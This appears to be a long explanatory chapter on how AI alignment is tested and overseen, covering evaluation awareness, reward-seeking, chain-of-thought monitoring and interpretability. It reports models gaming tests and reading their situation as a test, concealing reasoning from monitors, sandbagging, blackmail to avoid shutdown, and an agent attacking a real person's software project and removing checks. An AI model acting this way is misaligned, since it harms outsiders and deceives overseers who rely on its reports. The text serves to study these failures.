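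## Alignment tests and models that recognise them

In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University reported the nitrogen oxide emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official test, from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

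Until September 2017, Europe tested emissions only in the laboratory. New models then also had to pass a drive of at least an hour and a half on public roads, with instruments attached to the exhaust. The laboratory limit for a diesel was 80 milligrams per kilometre. To allow for the harder conditions on the road, regulators set the limit there at 168, then lowered it to 114 for new models from 2020. The road test is harder to cheat because software can't easily tell an official drive from an ordinary one.

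This was an adversarial Goodhart failure, and it required engineers who wanted to cheat. A language model may recognise a test even though its developer doesn't want it to.

### What an alignment test measures

An *alignment test* measures whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this a much harder scientific problem than measuring capability. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to do the safety work.

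A test's result depends on what the testers count. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan recounts Anthropic's example of a test that counts refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail everyone who needed help.

In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI wrote that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, "so we rely on proxies". Suppose testers try 300 situations and the model behaves well in all of them. A model that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of doing this. The testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is under 1%, but a model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail nearly 10,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the 300 situations are a fair sample of the tasks the model handles.

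### OpenAI's three methods

OpenAI's first method is a fixed set of tests, each built around a failure the company already knows about. The tests for its GPT-6.2 models include getting round explicit prohibitions, hiding obstacles from users, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can compare one model with the next and notice when an old fault returns. But fixed tests can't reveal a fault that nobody has thought of, and a new model may recognise a test that its predecessor treated as real.

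The second method is to observe models during training and in real work. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. A test written in advance would probably have missed this. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, observers cannot see what the model would have done next. Models are also hard to compare because their users and tasks keep changing.

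To make comparison easier, OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. When a model uses a tool, such as a command that searches files, a second model generates a plausible response. The task is real, but inconsistencies in the generated responses may reveal the simulation.

The third method is *adversarial auditing*. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to look for ways to make a model misbehave, and the agents change the task after each attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI turns these findings into fixed tests.

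An audit can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. Confusion about this caused an argument in 2025, after Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how the researchers set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options until it happened. An AISI report that July criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and having no control conditions, and compared them to 1970s claims about chimpanzees using sign language. The researchers replied that extreme examples help to identify real dangers, which is true as long as nobody treats them as an estimate of frequency.

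### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning, or chain of thought, that it might be in a test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported a rate of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, on its main set of behavioural tests. The rate was highest in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as resisting shutdown.

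Later measurements vary widely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through simulated hacking exercises for AISI. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses from its tools were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in fewer than 10%. Claude Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. It may have recognised the test while working less often than 45% of the time, because the question may have prompted the thought, but more often than 2%, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

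Awareness of being tested can also change a model's behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but the trained models also mentioned being tested more often. The Decoder reports that when researchers edited the models' reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed mentions of a test and less common if they added them. Some of the improvement was therefore probably due to the models recognising that they were being tested.

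If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, testers learn nothing from those runs about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. In the example above, suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten. Only 30 of the 300 runs are then informative, and the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 10%, rather than above about 1%.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test of its honesty may take extra care, which makes it look safer than it is. But if a model thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may ignore a warning because nobody could get hurt, and so look more dangerous than it is.

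OpenAI found something like the second effect in models that do a lot of *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone is training, testing or overseeing them. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what Volkswagen's cars did. OpenAI called this somewhat surprising. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that takes a warning as part of a puzzle may conclude that it is meant to get around the warning.

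Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production. If, for example, two models ignored 10% and 20% of warnings in a test but 2% and 5% in real work, a developer relying on the test would pick the right model but greatly overestimate how often either ignores a warning. The ranking could fail for a new model that interprets the test differently from the earlier ones.

### When a model's judgement and conduct differ

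Testers could avoid some of these difficulties by asking a model what it thinks is right. An incident in July 2026 gave AISI reason to examine how well a model's answers predict its conduct. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access but none of the usual safeguards. After other approaches failed, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person unconnected with the exercise. It also invented people to press for the code's acceptance. The attempt did no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

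In its reasoning, the model had treated its target as a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this in a safe replay. They edited the model's summary of its work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

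With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked under conditions where they said an attack would cause harm. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models, all versions of Claude. Even so, a questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching a model work, because a capable model can answer correctly about a situation and then act against that answer halfway through a long task.

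The researchers think that Mythos 5 uses a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid, and every one supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain them. The researchers suspect that training favours finishing the task, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

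They also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises to measure how common such attacks were. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to attack an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
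| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it found or expected the attack to be too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might well have gone ahead.

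The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic says they are less likely to take such destructive actions. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But the newer Claude models are also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition.

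### Training that teaches models to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may make this problem worse. A *reward-seeking* model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically. To distinguish them, a tester needs cases where what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants.

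In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They put the beliefs into training documents because a model might not believe such claims in its instructions, or might recognise them as a test.

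They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. These are the shares of runs in which each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

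Someone who tested only the late version that believed the grader was honest would have found that it almost always kept its word. The low rate of broken promises was real, but it depended on the model's belief that the grader was honest.

To check whether the late version was simply more suggestible, the researchers used disagreements over coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set it against users or developers, but their behaviour changed comparatively little when the disagreement didn't involve the grader. The strength of the trend varied across the 14 coding tests, and o3 is now an old model, so the size of the effect in current models may be quite different. In a separate experiment on an open model trained to cheat, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage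 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by making its training more varied. This may not work on a reward-seeking model, which will earn full marks on any task if it correctly guesses what the grader wants. Punishing bad behaviour might only teach it more about what graders reward. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that this kind of reasoning increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capability, so developers may be producing it unintentionally.

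Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". In some runs of the tests for reward-seeking, models also recognised the conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user because they thought the real graders wanted this.

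### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company, Anthropic had to judge how much to rely on its own alignment tests. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". One reason was how the models behaved in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one test, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

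Anthropic gave several arguments for "low". The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to act against a developer unnoticed. The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do great harm. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. If any of this is wrong, monitoring and security should prevent many possible disasters. The claim about missed misalignment relies partly on alignment tests, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

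Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

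The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it but did neither. A closer review might have raised or lowered their confidence, but their main objection is about method, and more clean results from the same tests wouldn't resolve it.

### How much a clean result is worth

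The value of a clean result depends on whether a dangerous model would have produced one too. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model is safe, and a safe model passes a test 99% of the time. The developer can then use Bayes' theorem to work out how confident to be after a pass, given the chance that a dangerous model would also pass.

| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Confidence that the model is safe, after a pass | After a failure |
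|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | 9% |
| 80% | 91.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 90.4% | 64% |

If better models recognise more tests and behave well in them, developers move down the table. A pass soon provides almost no evidence of alignment, but a failure remains alarming for much longer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has said that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 also said that a real person was simulated. Bad results can still change decisions. According to Associated Press, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of unauthorised behaviour.

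European regulators dealt with Volkswagen's software by testing cars on the road, and AI developers would also like to test in real conditions. This is riskier with AI, because a car that fails a road test only emits extra fumes, while an AI agent that fails a test on the real internet may attack someone. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its hacking tests, and Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many of its own tests that need internet access. This was a sensible response to the incidents, but models can recognise simulations more easily than the real internet.

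The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and plans for handling incidents. Real use provides evidence that a simulation can't, and developers can compare test results with that evidence, as OpenAI does, to see which tests still predict behaviour. They can also look for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises a test. Gradual deployment works best for failures that are frequent and small enough to learn from. It protects less against a model that behaves well until it gets a chance to do something irreversible.

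METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because model capabilities were limited. That reason won't hold if models keep improving, and alignment tests are becoming less able to replace it. If a model could do serious harm unnoticed, its developer needs safeguards that would work even if the model were misaligned, or evidence that remains valid when the model recognises that it is being tested.

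## Monitoring a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers or acts. Developers can have a second model, the *monitor*, read that text and flag signs of misconduct. This works during ordinary use as well as in tests, so it may catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

People can read a model's chain of thought, unlike the numbers inside its network, and it sometimes states a plan outright. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. But the text is still a proxy for the computation that produces the answer, and some of that computation never appears in it. The paper, written by roughly forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" and recommends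 using it alongside other safeguards.

### Why the text carries part of the computation

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer produces each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers, and that information can return to the bottom layer only as a token the model has written. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of reasoning. A problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, takes at least ten passes, so the model has to write down intermediate results at least nine times.

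This guarantees that the text contains information the model is using, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in the normal way. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, and a monitor can use that habit but can't depend on it.

The argument is most reassuring if the worst disasters require long planning. A model that wanted to copy itself out of a company's computers unnoticed would probably have to plan, but one that already controlled a power station might cause a disaster without much planning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that fewer dangerous actions will require written reasoning as companies trust models with more.

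Monitoring also benefits from the way developers train reasoning models. They mostly reward the result and leave the reasoning unscored, so a model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look innocent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns that training pressure on the reasoning text can make it less informative. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from this pressure in the long term.

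The policy may have a drawback. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could make models substantially better aligned. If it does, a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of visibility.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it gives the real reasons for what the model does. It is *monitorable* if a reader can use it to predict whatever they are looking for, such as misconduct.

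Suppose a company asks a model to repair a payroll program until it passes a set of tests. The model can't find the bug, so it turns to changing a test, and first writes, "This test looks out of date, so I'll change the total it expects." The text is unfaithful because it doesn't give the real reason for the change, but a monitor can still learn from it that the model is about to change a test, which is enough information to block the change.

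Now suppose the model writes, "The file ref_7 has the right totals, so I'll copy them." This text is faithful because it accurately states what the model does and why. But ref_7 is the answer key, and a monitor without that information won't detect a problem, so the text isn't monitorable by that monitor. If the developer gives the monitor a description of the files, it can use the same sentence as evidence of cheating.

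Monitorability depends partly on the monitor. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment in which monitors used reasoning text to predict whether answers were correct. The text's usefulness varied substantially with the monitor's ability and with whether it could see the original question. Good results on faithfulness don't establish monitorability, or vice versa, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing each.

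### Anthropic's hint experiments

Anthropic researchers tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

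Across six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. For the message about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19% for R1.

At a rate of 25%, silence means very little. Suppose a model uses a hint in half of its answers, and never mentions one it didn't use. Among the answers whose reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the share that relied on one is

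0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

A reader who finds no mention of a hint should lower their estimate only from 50% to 43%.

More reinforcement learning raised the disclosure rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The team also trained a model in six environments with a deliberate flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on almost every question, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

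These results show that an innocent-looking chain of thought does not prove good conduct. They are much weaker evidence about misconduct that takes planning, because a model can copy a hinted answer without any reasoning, even when the question is hard. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a 2026 benchmark, MonitorBench, that supports this distinction. Monitorability was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition also shaped the steps leading to it.

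### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests in 24 environments. Some resemble Anthropic's experiments, except that a monitor has to work out whether the hint changed the answer. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In a third group, the monitor has to use the model's reasoning or actions to predict something a grader can verify, such as whether the model cheated.

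The score, as *Monitoring Monitorability* defines it, is

true positive rate × true negative rate,

or the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of innocent runs that it clears.

| Monitor | Misbehaving runs flagged | Innocent runs cleared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
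| Reads fairly well | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |

Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. If only one run in 1,000 involves misconduct, a monitor that flags nothing is right 99.9% of the time but scores zero.

However, a monitor with a high score can still be impractical. Among 100,000 runs at that rate of misconduct, the last monitor in the table would catch 80 of the 100 bad runs but also raise 9,990 false alarms, too many to investigate by hand. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms may be tolerable when the response takes little effort, such as having the model try again.

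In almost every setting, OpenAI's monitors did much better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and answers. But results varied between tests, and monitorability was very low in a test for signs that a model was adjusting its judgement to please the user. The monitor doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it monitors. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already used the older GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini for cheating on coding tasks.

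OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. It trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a hundredfold, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But the small model needed more computation to produce each answer, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a *monitorability tax*. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one model didn't fit the trend.

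OpenAI also reported in December 2025 that monitorability changed little over two large reinforcement learning runs, but warned that the result might not hold for much larger runs.

### GPT-6 Astra

To base a safety argument on monitoring, a developer has to show that monitors can understand a model's written reasoning and that the model can't cause a catastrophe without it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists methods that researchers still need, including tests of what models can do without written reasoning.

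GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made both parts harder to show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can do far more without written reasoning than its predecessors. AISI's tests suggest that its time horizon without such reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of text, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer texts. But on some health questions, the patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answer, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for that answer. Anthropic had found the same failure in 2025 in much less capable models.

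A model can score higher on monitorability without being more candid. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, Astra's answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, the monitors did better because Astra was worse at concealing a violation, and OpenAI found no reduction in its intent to conceal it.

OpenAI also measures *controllability*, how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. Low controllability is reassuring because it suggests that a model would struggle to disguise its reasoning. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. Unlike in earlier models, this ability grew markedly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly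 reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and is still investigating the cause.

Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection. The company found no sign that Astra could do this on tasks that require long written reasoning, so the argument from the transformer's layers still seems to hold for those tasks. But fewer and fewer tasks require such reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its alignment tests were better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags can mean less misconduct or less detection. If the older model misbehaved in 1% of tasks and monitors caught 80% of the cases, they would flag 0.8% of tasks. If they flagged 0.4% of Astra's tasks, it could be misbehaving half as often, or just as often with monitors catching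 only 40% of the cases. Poorer detection probably doesn't explain the whole drop in flags, since OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions can be recognised without reading the model's reasoning. But the simulation can't fully make up for weaker monitoring.

### Why Pachocki wants a successor

In his November post for OpenAI on limits to pretraining loss, Pachocki gave "a successor to CoT monitors" as an example of what developers should have before crossing such a limit. He explains why in *An Alien Mind*: nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will extend its training to new situations, so developers have to check by observation. He considers this ability to check arguably more important than alignment methods, and chain-of-thought monitoring has been OpenAI's main way of doing it.

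He gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on it less and less:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models more capable without any written reasoning.

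The third connects monitoring to loss. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower loss and some changes to a network's design both improve reasoning without a chain of thought. If the network in the earlier example could run its 100 layers four times for each token, it would have to go through the text only twice to solve the 1,000-step problem. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites a press report that Astra uses such a looped design, and wants every leading company to publish how its models' ability to reason without a chain of thought changes with loss.

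So the progress that Pachocki wants to limit also weakens the tool that developers use to check its results. This is a strong argument for having a replacement before going much further, but a weaker one for using loss as the limit, because the same OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still produce a model that is harder to monitor.

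The milestone is also vague. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's internal activity, but doesn't say how well a successor would have to work. A testable milestone might require the successor to detect misconduct in runs without written reasoning as reliably as current monitors do in runs with a lot of it.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to IT之家, he adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request, so the trend isn't confined to OpenAI. But he thinks that if developers strengthen their monitors in step with their models, the monitors can still help catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a restricted computing environment or tampering with an evaluation.

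His examples are well chosen because both usually involve actions that leave evidence. A model that breaks out of a restricted environment has to run commands, and a capable monitor may recognise what they do even if the model wrote nothing about them.

Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect. If a model does poor work on a safety experiment, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back. OpenAI's system card gives this as an example of misconduct that is hard to identify conclusively from actions alone. A stronger monitor can't find a motive in text that doesn't contain it. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, more computation also improved a monitor's results faster when it could read the chain of thought, so developers may gain less from stronger monitors as models write out less of their reasoning.

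## Interpretability: reading what a model represents

If a model has a motive it never writes down, the motive is somewhere in the numbers the network computes to produce its answer. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour in terms of those computations. Its most ambitious version would produce a full semantic model, letting an inspector look up what a system knows and intends instead of inferring it from tests.

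### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve of. Most plans are too complicated for a person to follow. Some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

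But the predictor can't forecast a faked video correctly unless its internal calculations represent the fact that the video will be faked. In this sense, they contain the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an added part that uses these calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious way is to train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers remain truthful in other cases.

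Two different reporters would score perfectly in that training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms, while a *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Video shows a diamond | Diamond is there | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | "No" | "No" |
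| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | Yes | No | "No" | "No" |
| The camera receives a perfect fake video | Yes | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which nobody can label correctly from the video. A person who tried would write "yes", and training would then penalise the translator for telling the truth. Without such mistakes, both reporters have the same training loss, so nothing in the data favours the translator. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera.

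### Activations and features

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called an *activation*. Researchers first hoped that each position in the list, or *neuron*, would stand for one concept. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that this was sometimes true in image models, where one neuron detected cars by the wheels underneath. In language models, most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas.

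The usual explanation is *superposition*. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Researchers can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the neurons' activations by the concept's direction, number by number, and adding up the results. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so it is easy to identify. If the first two are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for each is only 0.5. This interference is tolerable because few of the model's concepts are relevant to any one piece of text.

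A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the directions. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of *features* from a large dictionary:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here each d is a direction of length 1, each f is the strength of that feature (zero for most of them), and b is a fixed offset. Training on a great many activations minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the error in the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features used, so training favors short descriptions that are nearly right. Suppose one description of an activation has an error of 0.20 and a total strength of 2, while a longer one has an error of 0.10 and a total strength of 5. If λ is 0.02, the longer description has the lower total, 0.20 against 0.24. If λ is 0.05, the shorter one does, 0.30 against 0.35. Researchers choose λ, so the features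 they find depend partly on that choice.

The training loss does not name features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a person or another model has to name each feature afterwards, by identifying what the passages where it is most active have in common. Researchers can test a name by changing the feature's strength. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

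Features combine into *circuits*. When a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. An *attribution graph* maps such a chain for a single answer by estimating how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

### Descriptions in English

Reading thousands of features is slow, and a newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates activations directly into English. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards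 the verbaliser when the reproduction is close.

The pair could in principle invent a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the training never rewards truth, and the descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Further training didn't make these rarer. The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. For example, when the model reads a passage about a Korean dynasty, the description may mention a king who doesn't appear in the passage.

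Since no person labels the answers, this method avoids part of the diamond problem, though perhaps not all of it. The verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained it on summaries another Claude model wrote after reading the text. Such a summary is what a reader would say about the text, and a human simulator would say something uncomfortably similar.

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions go further than that. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text. The activations therefore contained knowledge that the model couldn't or wouldn't report,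 which is what Christiano and colleagues wanted to extract. The test was easier than their problem, though, because the researchers had the right answers and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone. Neither known answers nor a stronger model is available to check the last row of the diamond table.

### What the methods leave out

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, those features cover about 3% of them. Rare concepts are more likely to be missing than common ones, because a sparse autoencoder mostly learns what appears often in its training data.

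For the descriptions in English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation).

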